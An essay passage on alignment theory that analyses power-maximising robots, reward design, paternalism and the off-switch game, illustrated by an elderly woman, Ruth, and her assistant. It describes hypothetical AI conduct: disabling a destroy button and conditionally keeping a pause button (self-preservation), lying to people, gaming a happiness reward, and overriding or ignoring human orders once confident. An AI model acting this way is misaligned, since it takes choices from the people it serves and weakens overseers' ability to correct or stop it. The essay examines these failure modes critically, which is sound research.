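Here $Q$ is the expected long-run score, which is always negative, and a larger $\beta_r$ means stricter maximisation. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite partly so that the system keeps exploring. They also worry that their measure misses some aspects of power, and that a strict maximiser might drive those to terrible levels. In their experiment $\beta_r$ was 5, so an action whose score is twice as bad as another's is 32 times less likely to be chosen. This gives only modest protection, because if the measure overrates a harmful action and the only alternative scores twice as badly, the system still takes the harmful one 97%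 of the time.

### What the power measure would lead a robot to do

Most of the evidence for the proposal comes from small worked cases. In one, a robot dividing resources between two people usually splits them equally, unless concentrating the resources on one person creates far more power. In another, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. In the 2025 calculation, the robot asks for confirmation twice before obeying. The 2026 version also counts the delay from asking, and the robot asks once.

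The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, but in one calculation, where its help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100, it did so only if the chance of a press at each step was below about 1 in 11.

The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose Ruth and Omar would share a parking space if each expected the other to share, but each correctly expects the other to grab it. The robot could leave both with more options by telling each that the other had agreed to share. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for such lies, but say it isn't clear that effects like this are undesirable, since they occur only when total power rises. That reply works only if the measure already captures what matters, and most people would object to the lie even if it gave them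 more options.

Heitzig and Potham ran one simulation, in which a robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't test the part of the formula that deals with inequality.

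$P$ also rises whenever somebody is left out, because every person adds a positive amount to the sum inside the logarithm. If Ruth has 5 bits and Omar has 1, $P$ is 0.91, but for Ruth alone it is 5. The least powerful people add most to the sum, so leaving them out raises the score most. Heitzig and Potham fix the list of people in advance, so the robot cannot gain this way within their model, but both papers leave open how a real system would identify who counts as human. If its training could change that judgment, the system would have an incentive to stop recognising the people the formula was meant to protect.

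### Failing to recognise people, and caring about things

Rewards for happiness also have to specify whose happiness counts, and the human brain doesn't seem to have a built-in list. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that people have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch, and that sympathy spreads from whatever triggers them. Sympathy reliably extends to family members but not to bacteria, and people differ on the cases in between. Some care about flies, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change their mind after reading a blog post or because their friends have started to care.

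An agent that copied this arrangement could fail to register a person. In humans, according to *Social drives 1*, this can happen when someone attends to a person's deformities instead of their face, or sees the person as an automaton without real desires. Sympathy then never starts, however obvious the suffering. An assistant that recognises people by their faces, walk and speech might likewise stop registering Ruth after a stroke that changed all three, just when she needed more help.

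Byrnes would leave the human drive to enjoy an enemy's suffering out of a machine, so the machine would be indifferent, not hostile, to a person it didn't recognise. Indifference from a powerful machine could still be disastrous, since most people are indifferent to bacteria and kill them without a thought.

The agent could also care about something that feels nothing. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and, more controversially, LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help. Insects might be another example if they aren't sentient, but Byrnes takes no position on whether they are. The harm is that the agent spends time and resources on these things, which might leave little for people.

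The assistant can exploit either mistake to earn reward. Suppose the company rewards it for the total happiness of everyone it detects, and its detector mistakes dolls that laugh when switched on for happy people. The assistant could then earn more by switching on a shelf of dolls than by spending an afternoon with Ruth. If the company rewards average happiness instead, the assistant gains by failing to recognise anyone who is miserable.

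A stricter detector would ignore more dolls but miss more people. Engineers can measure that trade-off for dolls and stroke patients because they know which of them are people, but they can't measure it for flies or chatbots until someone decides whether the reward should count them.

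## Overriding people's choices for their own good

Suppose the company fixes all the earlier problems. The assistant recognises Ruth and her neighbours, nobody can tamper with the measurement, and the reward for helping Ruth is exactly how well her life goes. The pension office offers her a lump sum or a monthly payment. Ruth wants the lump sum, but the assistant correctly predicts that the monthly payment would be better for her. It could tell her so, or it could submit the form for the monthly payment while she is asleep. If she would ignore the advice, submitting the form earns more reward.

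### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests three conditions for one person to act paternalistically towards another:

- The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

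Sending the form meets all three conditions. Dworkin counts lying and withholding information that a person has a right to as interference, so force isn't required. *Internal and External Paternalism* notes that an early essay of Dworkin's dealt only with liberty of action. The wider definition matters for an assistant that mostly talks. Hiding the pension letter purely to spare Ruth the worry would be paternalism as well as manipulation.

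Human officials and relatives usually have mixed motives, so it can be hard to tell whether they meet the last condition. An agent that cares only about Ruth's welfare meets it in everything it does to her.

Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how far it should go. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. The man speaks only Japanese, so the people nearby can't warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as holding that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

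Dworkin also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A "weak" paternalist would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but only a "strong" paternalist would restrain one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Ruth may want the lump sum because she has misread the tax table, or because she would like to take her sister on a cruise while they can both still walk. The reward for overruling her is the same in both cases unless the company's measure of welfare distinguishes between them.

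### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson described a world run this way in the story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction (1947). Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A man named Underhill tells one of them that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, and it answers that this is impossible under its Prime Directive. When he later drives through a stop light, another humanoid pulls him over and politely explains that driving is "really much too dangerous for human beings", and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

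The humanoids go on to take over all work and forbid anything risky. They operate on the brains of people who resist, including their own inventor, who comes out of surgery saying he is happy. At the end they drive Underhill home, and he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard reads the story as a reply to Asimov, whose robots were also benevolent. Williamson's humanoids are honest about their purpose and aren't hostile. They promise both to obey people and to protect them, and they put protection first whenever the two conflict. Williamson later traced the story's emotional force to his childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where the adults guarded him so closely that he felt trapped by people he loved.

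A better measure of welfare might rule out the brain surgery, which is wireheading of others, but it would not rule out the ban on driving, because the humanoids are better drivers than people.

### When a better judge overrides

Suppose that one of Ruth's two pension options would leave her 10 units of welfare better off than the other. The assistant picks the better option with probability 0.9 and Ruth with probability 0.8. If the assistant decides, she gains $(0.9 - 0.8) \times 10 = 1$ unit on average. In general, an agent that maximises welfare overrides when

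$$(p_A - p_H)\,S > v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_H$ are the agent's and the person's chances of choosing well, $S$ is what is at stake and $v$ is the value of choosing for oneself. Here the assistant overrides Ruth unless $v$ is more than 1.

This assumes that Ruth loses something whenever the assistant decides for her. She might mind only when it blocks something she wanted. The reward would then need a much larger penalty for each blocked choice, because the whole gain comes from decisions on which she and the assistant disagree, which are 26% of the total if their mistakes are independent.

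| Assistant's accuracy | Average gain per decision | How often it disagrees with Ruth | Average gain per blocked choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0 | 32% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 23% | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.9 | 21% | 9.2 |

If the company values each blocked choice at 5 units, the assistant with an accuracy of 0.90 leaves Ruth alone, but the one with an accuracy of 0.95 overrules her. The company would see no paternalism when it tested the earlier model, but would see a good deal after an upgrade that improved the assistant's judgment.

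Giving every choice the same fixed value also protects the wrong decisions. With $v = 1$ and the same gap in accuracy, the assistant takes over whenever more than 10 units are at stake. It would let Ruth choose her breakfast but not whether to have an operation or get married, although most people would rather give up the choice of breakfast.

If Ruth follows the assistant's advice half the time and otherwise relies on her own judgment, her accuracy rises to 0.85 and the gain from overriding her falls to 0.5. The gain reaches zero only if she always follows the advice.

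The calculation can also go wrong because its inputs are wrong. An assistant that thinks it is right 90% of the time, when it is actually right 70% of the time, expects to gain 1 unit by overriding Ruth but leaves her 1 unit worse off. Overriding Ruth can also change her accuracy. Pope lists the developmental value of choice, the idea that people learn to choose by choosing, among the arguments in the debate over paternalism. If Ruth gets out of practice because the assistant overrides her, and her accuracy slips to 70%, the gain from overriding her doubles, which gives the assistant more reason to keep doing it.

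### Why an uncertain agent asks first

One hope is that a machine will not override people's choices if it is unsure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know how much utility its plan would produce. The robot can carry out the plan immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

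Suppose the assistant is considering selling Ruth's car. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the sale would benefit her by 10 units and a 30% chance that it would harm her by 10. Selling the car at once is worth $7 - 3 = 4$ on average. If Ruth knows which is true and always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 7, because she will stop the sale exactly when it would hurt her. Even if the assistant is 99% sure that the sale would benefit her, asking is worth 9.9 and selling at once is worth 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never does better by disabling its off switch if the person overseeing it is perfectly rational.

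Now suppose that Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, and that the assistant is right about the sale with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Acting is worth $20p - 10$ and asking is worth $10p - 10e$, so asking is better only when

$$e < 1 - p$$

The assistant asks Ruth only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, acting is worth 8 and asking is worth 7, so overriding her gains one unit, as it did with the pension.

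For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\mu$ is the robot's best guess of the plan's value and $\sigma^2$ is its uncertainty. $\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow a plan as its value rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The only term that favours waiting is multiplied by $\sigma^2$, so it vanishes as the robot grows confident, leaving only the expected loss from letting a fallible person interfere.

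Overriding a person's choice is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Keeping the robot permanently unsure of what people want isn't a good solution either, because a robot that knows too little can't do much for them. Its usefulness drops more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

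They also point out that the person's response is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot has other sources, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide by itself. This limitation matters a great deal in Ruth's house, because the assistant has years of her conversations to consult.

I think the more basic weakness is in why the robot defers.

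The assistant treats Ruth's answer as evidence about what is good for her. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to keep it. Owning the car gives Ruth no right to decide in the game, so once the assistant can predict her interests better than she can, it has no further use for her answer.

A designer could value the stop command separately from the plan. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the robot's task. This approach would protect Ruth's power to halt the assistant, but not her choice of the lump sum.

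### How obedience fades

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's orders. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the person would really prefer. They prove that unless the person is perfectly rational, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys.

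In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions and did not always pick the best one. The robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It gained more in the long run from disobeying people who made more mistakes, but it took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose the assistant's model of Ruth includes her desire for money, warmth and sleep, but can't represent her desire for her sister's company. Every Sunday she orders a taxi across town to see her sister, which costs money and leaves her cold and tired. The assistant can explain these orders only as mistakes, and it becomes more confident about her other wants as it collects more orders. Milli and colleagues found that robots with such gaps disobeyed too often and could do worse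 than robots that simply followed orders. Robots given extra, irrelevant features to consider were more obedient, and still did better than robots that simply followed orders.

The theoretically best robot combines Ruth's orders with its prior beliefs about her preferences, so it also gives her orders too little weight if it overestimates how often she errs. A simpler robot ignores its prior beliefs and infers whichever preferences make her orders most likely. A wrong estimate of her error rate scales all those inferred preferences equally, so the simpler robot's choices stay the same.

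The simpler robot can also help detect when its model is missing features. After a single order, it should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of preferences will usually make the order the best choice. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether it would have agreed with each one taken alone. If it often wouldn't have, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen those of the others.

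Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience for now. Their simulated people made only random errors, and they acknowledge that real people's errors are not so simple. An assistant that treated the effects of Ruth's grief or stubbornness as random errors could still misread her.

### Whose idea of a good life?

People face the same problem when they decide for strangers. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment in which 303 people in Cologne decided which options another participant could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months. The deciders could remove up to two options, though they gained nothing by doing so and could send advice instead.

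Participants removed the least patient option from another participant's menu 32.7% of the time, the middle option 11.6% and the most patient option 5.1%. About 38% never removed anything. When participants did restrict a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the other person in 65% of cases and worse in about a quarter.

Ambuehl and colleagues found that people restricted others' options at least as often when every payment came a week later, so they weren't just protecting others from the lure of immediate cash. They did pay some attention to what the other person wanted, setting stricter limits for people who described themselves as impatient and regretful than for people who were impatient and happy about it.

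Among the deciders who restricted menus at all, the more patient ones set stricter limits. The most patient fifth let others take about €1 less today than the least patient fifth did, out of a possible difference of €5. Ambuehl and colleagues call this ideals-projective paternalism, meaning that people behave as though their own aspirations were right for everyone. If the deciders had been trying to save others from temptations they gave in to themselves, the least patient should have set the strictest limits.

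People who limited others' options also expected them to choose much as they would themselves, so they misjudged how many people their limits would affect. Among the most patient quarter of those who set limits, 29.5% underestimated this number, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter.

The sums were small and the recipients were strangers, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat their mothers. But the deciders' choices did predict whether they supported real policies, such as alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. The empathic robot and Hewson's kindness would project their ideals in the same way, and a very patient agent of this kind might never let Ruth spend her savings.

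### Telling the cases apart

Hardly anyone rejects all paternalism. People pull a child out of the path of a car without asking, and even Mill thought that with children, the burden of proof lies with whoever objects to interfering. Dworkin describes an argument for stepping in when someone is suicidal: we all know we could become depressed, so we would all agree in advance to a short intervention to find out whether depression is the cause and try to treat it. Someone with advanced dementia may need protection for years.

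Suppose an AI assistant sees Ruth at the front door in slippers at two in the morning, with snow outside. She may not know that the path is icy, she may have dementia and think she is late for a job she left thirty years ago, or she may know about the ice and want to see the snow. A reward based on predicted welfare could favour locking the door in all three cases, because the danger of a fall is the same. Most people would want the assistant to warn her if she doesn't know about the ice, fetch someone to walk with her if she has dementia, and find her boots if she wants to see the snow.

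To distinguish these cases, the reward would have to depend on how Ruth is deciding as well as on what happens to her. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 offers a model. Its test is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The Act forbids inferring incapacity merely from an unwise choice. The test also applies to each decision separately, so Ruth might be unable to manage her pension but able to decide whom to visit.

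The reward would also have to penalize the assistant more the longer and the more heavily it interferes. Holding the man back from the bridge for a minute, until an interpreter arrives, restricts him far less than banning him from bridges. The reward would need a record of what Ruth agreed to while she was well, such as letting the assistant call her sister if she ever goes out confused at night. This record can't settle everything, because a person with dementia may come to enjoy things she would once have refused.

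The right reward is less clear when Ruth understands the risk and chooses it anyway. If the reward treats her autonomy as one more good to maximise, the assistant can take choices away now to give her more later. Dworkin notes that people defend bans on mind-destroying drugs in this way, and that Mill used a similar argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. The same reasoning could justify stopping Ruth from driving or eating butter, since a stroke would take away more of her choices than the ban would. Kantians reject this trade because they think we must always respect adults' decisions about their own lives, however mistaken. An assistant built on that view would need a rule against overriding competent choices, whatever the expected gain in welfare.

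Any such rule can give the assistant an incentive to judge people incompetent. If it may override Ruth only when she is confused, it gains by concluding that she is confused whenever overriding her would earn more reward. It could also make her confused, as the opioid in her tea would. So someone whose decision the assistant can't influence would have to judge both whether she is confused and what caused it.

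## Why human caregivers rarely drug or manipulate the people they love

Ruth's niece Nina has a two-year-old son, Leo, who screams at bedtime. There is an allergy medicine in the bathroom cabinet that would make him drowsy. Nina hates to hear him cry, and if Byrnes is right about Sympathy Reward, her brain rewards her when he is content, much as the company rewards Ruth's assistant for smiles. She also has more power over Leo than the assistant has over Ruth. She decides what he eats and drinks, and she could tell him almost anything because he can't check. Yet instead of giving him the medicine, she sits on the floor next to his cot and sings until he falls asleep.

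Most of us would expect a caregiver not to drug or manipulate someone she loves. Hibbard relied on the same expectation when he used his love for his wife to defend happiness rewards. If ordinary people have a reward they could maximize by doing something terrible, and they don't do it, something must be holding them back, and a designer would want to know what it is.

### How far the claim holds

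People can game a reward for looking after someone. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, retells how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, so she started force-feeding the boy water. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, and she emptied the dustpan onto the floor to sweep them up again. Christian compares the girls to a football-playing program from the 1990s, which earned a small reward for taking possession of the ball and learned to vibrate against it, "taking possession" many times a second.

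So Nina's restraint can't be due to people being bad at spotting shortcuts. The dollar depended only on visits to the toilet, but Nina seems to be moved by more than whether Leo is quiet. Christian also points out that parents use payments like this as a short-term tactic to serve wider aims.

Adults have taken the shortcut too, if Byrnes is right that sympathy partly motivated lobotomies. Parental love also varies enormously. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (2003) write that both theory and observation lead us to expect maternal behaviour to range from total self-sacrifice to deliberately killing the child.

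The claim that caregivers rarely drug or manipulate the people they love is also partly true by definition. If a father sedated his children every night to get a quiet evening, many of us would conclude that he didn't really love them. If we exclude counterexamples this way, the claim can't be false, so it is better to ask what restrains people who are responsible for someone, whether or not they love that person.

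There are several possible answers, and they differ in when they expect the restraint to give way.

| What might hold Nina back | When it should stop working |
| --- | --- |
| She has no drug that is good enough | Someone invents one |
| Natural selection favoured parents whose children survived | Parents face options that their ancestors never had |
| She is attached to Leo in particular | The carer has no such attachment to the recipient |
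| She wants him to manage without her one day | The recipient will never live independently |
| Other people, and eventually Leo, would think badly of her | The people whose opinions she values would approve |

### Lack of means

Nina can lie to Leo or give him the allergy medicine, but she has no drug that would keep him blissful for life without harming him. The medicine would only make him sleepy and would wear off by morning, and giving it to him every night could do him real damage.

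Lack of means therefore explains why no parent keeps a child in permanent bliss, but not why Nina sings tonight. If it were the main reason caregivers don't drug the people they love, that would be worrying, because a sufficiently capable machine with the same motives might invent the missing drug.

### Selection for surviving children

Tooby and Cosmides argue that natural selection shaped a mother's feelings to make her act in ways that, in ancestral conditions, increased her number of descendants. In evolutionary terms, a child is valuable mainly for the offspring it will go on to have. A mother who was satisfied with a smiling baby and didn't notice that it had stopped eating would have had fewer grandchildren than one who noticed.

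No mother could game this check, since making a baby look happy does nothing to raise the number of its future children. But selection left Nina with feelings rather than a goal of maximising that number. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that people care about children without trying to maximise their genetic fitness. The essay expresses doubt that the similarity between these goals is reassuring, because optima often lie at extremes. Two goals can recommend the same behaviour on every ordinary day and still have very different best outcomes.

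Selection therefore gives some reason to expect people to treat children well in conditions like those our ancestors lived in. It doesn't protect children from being given a safe drug for lifelong bliss, because our ancestors never had to decide whether to use one.

Selection wouldn't have made parental love unconditional either. Tooby and Cosmides expect a mother's attachment to rise and fall with cues that once predicted the burdens and benefits of raising a child, such as the child's health, her own health, her expected resources and whether others will help. On their account, love is often strong, but it can be weak or even negative when the burdens are great enough.

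Tooby and Cosmides were commenting on work by the anthropologist Arthur Wolf, who studied families in Taiwan that gave away their daughters. In his reply, Wolf reports that a girl born between 1890 and 1915 had a 68% chance of being adopted before her first birthday in Hu-hsi, in the Pescadores Islands, compared with 4% in Tung-kang, in southern Taiwan. Tooby and Cosmides stress that the families moved these girls to other carers and did not abandon them. They suggest that parents may have cultivated less intimacy with daughters who would leave home when they married. Another commentator objected that we can't infer what the mothers felt from adoption rates, which seems right. The rates do show that the treatment of daughters could differ greatly between places not far apart.

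### Attachment to one person

Suppose someone offered to replace Leo with a more cheerful two-year-old. An agent rewarded for the happiness of whoever is in the cot would favour the exchange, but Nina would be horrified.

A possible explanation from Tooby and Cosmides is that people form what they call deep engagements, in which each person values the other and both recognise that neither could be replaced. These relationships work as insurance, because they give a person at least one friend who will stay even when helping is no longer in that friend's interest. If this is right, drugging a friend into contentment would also damage what makes the friend valuable, since someone in a stupor can't value you in return or help you.

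*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* describes love as a drive with two parts. The brain simulates what another person wants and finds it rewarding to think of them getting it, and it also finds the person's existence rewarding. The hypothesis assumes that people can already simulate others, since they need to predict and coordinate with them, so love only has to make them care about the result.

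A drive like this would protect Ruth from the drugged tea, because she doesn't want to be drugged, and from any plan to replace her with someone happier. It would protect Leo less well, because he wants to put a fork in the electric socket and has no view about allergy medicine. It would also do little to stop a carer from changing what someone wants, because persuading Ruth not to care about her pension would leave her with no unfulfilled wishes about it.

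If attachment restrains carers, they should be most tempted to drug or manipulate people they don't know well. Someone who has to settle 30 residents on a night shift has the same reason to want quiet as Nina, but is much less attached to the people in their care.

### Preparing someone to do without you

Care often involves making people unhappy for a while. *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims a carer might have: to promote what is objectively good for the other person, to promote what that person regards as good, or to provide resources that let the person pursue goals without help, whatever those goals turn out to be.

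*How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele and colleagues, 2025) compares care with dominance. In both, one person has more power or resources than the other. Under dominance, the weaker person's goals give way to the stronger person's, but in care, the stronger person helps because the weaker one needs it. This help often makes the weaker person more capable.

Max Kleiman-Weiner has turned this aim into a model with two periods. In the developmental period the carer and the learner are together, and in the autonomous period the learner has to act alone. Good care maximises the learner's expected utility in the second period. One could write this as

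$$\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t>T} u_t \,\Big|\, c\Big]$$

where $c$ is how the carer behaves, $T$ is the time at which the carer leaves and $u_t$ is the learner's utility at time $t$. The table applies it to Leo a few years from now, with invented scores.

| What Nina does | Leo's happiness this morning | How well he does later without her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties his shoelaces for him | 2 | 0 |
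| Lets him struggle and then shows him how | −1 | 5 |
| Gives him something to keep him calm | 3 | −4 |

A reward for Leo's happiness this morning favours the medicine. Kleiman-Weiner's objective leaves out the middle column and favours the struggle. It can also favour letting a child take some manageable risks, because complete protection leaves the child unprepared.

Taken literally, though, the objective places no value on childhood itself, so a miserable upbringing would score higher than a happy one if it produced slightly more capable adults. The carer can also affect what $u_t$ measures, so Nina could score well by raising Leo to be satisfied with very little. Kleiman-Weiner notes that the best strategy is generally too hard to compute, and suggests that methods such as maximising empowerment might approximate it. That would bring back the problem of the copilot that hovered to keep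 the pilot's options open.

Parents' behaviour fits the model only in part. In the same symposium, Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard ask why parents in rich countries so often take over tasks that children could do themselves. In their model, a parent considers how able the child seems and the rewards and downsides of letting the child try. Suppose Leo's success would be worth 10 and waiting would take away 3. If Nina thinks he has a 50% chance of tying the laces, she should wait, because 5 is more than 3. If she thinks his chance is only 20%, she takes over. Data from more than 400 American parents and their preschool children confirmed that beliefs about ability and rewards influence when parents step in, and that parents often misjudge both. Lower-income parents took over more, and the researchers are studying whether these parents see the downsides differently.

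Even parents who want their children to be independent often interfere too much, so good intentions alone are not a good reason to expect a machine with the same aim to interfere less.

The aim also fits Ruth less well than Leo, because she isn't preparing for a life without care. Thomas and colleagues think people looking after elderly parents may still choose to support their parents' goals, even ones they consider unwise. Christian thinks a hospice nurse keeps something of the same spirit by preparing a patient for an experience the patient must go through alone. Both ideas seem right, but they rest more on respect for the person's wishes and dignity than on any gain in ability.

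### The child as a future judge

A parent who stops a child from putting metal in a socket can expect the child to be grateful as an adult. Christian lists this future gratitude as one possible justification for overruling children, along with the parent's own wishes, the child's "higher" goals and some objective idea of well-being.

Nina might hold back from giving Leo the medicine because he may one day ask why he remembers so little of being three. The prospect of his judgment restrains her much less when her influence also shapes how he will judge her. If she brings him up to share her religion, her politics and her contempt for his father's family, he may thank her for all three. The earlier argument about Ruth's wants before and after persuasion applies more strongly to Leo, because a toddler has few settled wants against which to judge the influence.

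The claim that caregivers rarely manipulate the people they love is weaker than the claim that they rarely drug them, because every upbringing shapes what a child wants. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik thinks that good caregivers pass on their values but also give children a protected place to experiment, invent their own goals and even reject what they have learned. This leaves the child some means of disagreeing later. Many caregivers try to do this, but few would claim that they never steered a child towards their own preferences.

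### Approval Reward

Byrnes attributes this restraint to Approval Reward. People enjoy it when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and it hurts when that person seems to think badly of them. Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that the reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It then spreads to situations where the other person is absent and the reaction is only imagined.

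Suppose that at three in the morning, Nina thinks of giving Leo the medicine. Out of sympathy, she is drawn to the idea, because he would stop crying. But it also reminds her of her doctor, her own mother or a friend whose children she admires, and she feels a flash of shame before she has opened the cabinet. Approval Reward responds to the plan, whereas the smile counter in Ruth's kitchen can respond only to what the camera records after the assistant has acted.

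Because this can happen thousands of times a day, Byrnes thinks it shapes what people want to be like as well as what they do. We tend to endorse the desires that would impress our friends if they could read our minds, and treat the rest as mere urges. Nina may feel an urge to sedate Leo but also want to be a patient mother, and she identifies with wanting to be patient.

Approval can make patience pleasant, too. Byrnes thinks someone saving for a car is probably already enjoying the saving, by feeling proud and telling friends about the plan, even though they seem to be giving up pleasure now for a reward in three months. Nina may likewise feel some pride as she sits on the floor singing.

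Byrnes also thinks Approval Reward is why people respect refusals. He agrees with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that if normal people were trying to help some creatures, and the creatures really disliked the proposed help, the people would try something else. Sympathy alone would respond only to how happy the creatures were afterwards.

*Social drives 1* bases its claim that approval usually beats sympathy on a judgment from everyday life, not on measurements of either drive. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths mostly lack Approval Reward and also have weak Sympathy Reward. If so, they can't be used to test the claim, because their behavior doesn't show what strong sympathy would do by itself.

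Approval Reward also doesn't by itself rule out drugs. It pushes Nina towards whatever the people she admires would praise. If her doctor, her mother and all her friends recommended a nightly dose, she might feel proud of giving it and guilty about leaving Leo to cry. In a family that trusted its surgeon, Approval Reward might have made relatives more willing to agree to a lobotomy.

People can even change whose approval they seek. A commenter on the 2025 essay, who had been "pathologically selfless", describes replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character of their choosing. The commenter then began to feel proud of selfish acts and stopped feeling much when loved ones died. One anonymous account is weak evidence about people in general, but it describes a way to game Approval Reward without deceiving anyone else.

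### What people say about pleasure machines

According to the forum post *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine*, most people turn down the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine once they realise they want more than pleasure. They also want to visit Costa Rica, for example, or to help the people they love succeed.

A commenter replied that these may just be further wants for a burst of dopamine, so a machine that worked properly would have to stimulate wanting, and perhaps learning, as well as liking. That would keep people in the machine. But people decide whether to enter based on the wants they have now, and a promise to satisfy their future wants by changing those wants may not appeal to them.

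Refusing the machine for yourself is different from refusing it for somebody else. Nina might turn it down because she wants a real life, but still be tempted to use it on a friend in unbearable pain. Or she might happily get in herself but think it outrageous to force anyone else in. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers it obvious that normal people would not put others into such machines against their will.

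Even if that is true, we still don't know which motive is responsible. To separate the explanations, you could ask people to choose for their own child and for a miserable stranger, tell them that the machine is perfectly safe, and then add that nobody will ever find out. Secrecy should make people more willing if fear of discovery restrains them, but it should make little difference if they are attached to the child as a person. Pride would be harder to rule out, since people can feel ashamed of an act that only they know about.

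### If your brother became a dictator

Alex Turner has used human affection to question the argument that slightly wrong values are fatal in a powerful machine. *People care about each other even though they have imperfect motivational pointers?* (2022) illustrates the argument with a raffle whose winner can choose one prize. A book is worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has a typical error of 1. The other prizes are widgets worth 1 each, with a typical error of 4. If the winner takes whichever prize seems best, more widgets mean a greater chance that one seems better than the book. When the winner values the book correctly, that chance is about 12% with 10 widgets and 71% with 100. A machine that searches through a trillion plans would likewise tend to choose one that it badly overrates.

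Turner replies that this proves too much. Turner's brother cares about Turner in an ordinary, imperfect way, yet if he became a superintelligent dictator, Turner would still expect the future to hold a lot of value, at least for Turner. So either the brother's concern is perfect, or Turner would in fact find that future worthless, or the argument is wrong. Turner thinks it is wrong, partly because a sensible person who knows that searching through a trillion plans favours mistakes won't make decisions that way. By the time the essay came out, Turner considered its presentation somewhat confused, but its question about human care is still a good one.

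One commenter replied that introspection can't settle the question. Turner might sincerely intend to change course on noticing that the brother was unhappy, but the ability to notice this is also imperfect and could fail in exactly the cases where the plan goes wrong. The commenter recalled having definite beliefs at age five about what they would be like as an adult, many of which turned out to be false.

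That commenter also suggested how Turner could avoid the problem. Concern for another person may count as perfect, for the purposes of the argument, if it leads you to correct your mistakes as you learn more. "Do what my brother wants" is a fairly simple aim, even though what he wants is very complicated. On this view, people can care well about each other without having an accurate list of each other's values, so long as they keep checking what those values are.

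### Does restraint depend on the other person's power?

Another commenter thought Turner had overlooked how people learned to care. For thousands of years, people have hurt those they loved by giving them what they thought was good for them. The victims objected, philosophers and scientists drew lessons from the objections, and each generation inherited a better idea of how to look after someone. This worked only because the people being hurt had enough power to make others listen. If someone from the Stone Age, who lived with hunger and constant pain, were given godlike power, they might think the kindest gift was endless pleasure for everyone, whether or not people agreed to it.

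Others doubted this. One replied that Stone Age people who understood what they were doing would probably give their friends and families many good things. Ancient Greek philosophers valued flourishing, and not all of them were devoted to pleasure, so enthusiasm for forcing bliss on people may be a modern product of utilitarian thinking. The first commenter then argued that many people in the Middle Ages sincerely held religious and national ideals that would have been catastrophic for others if they had had the power to impose them.

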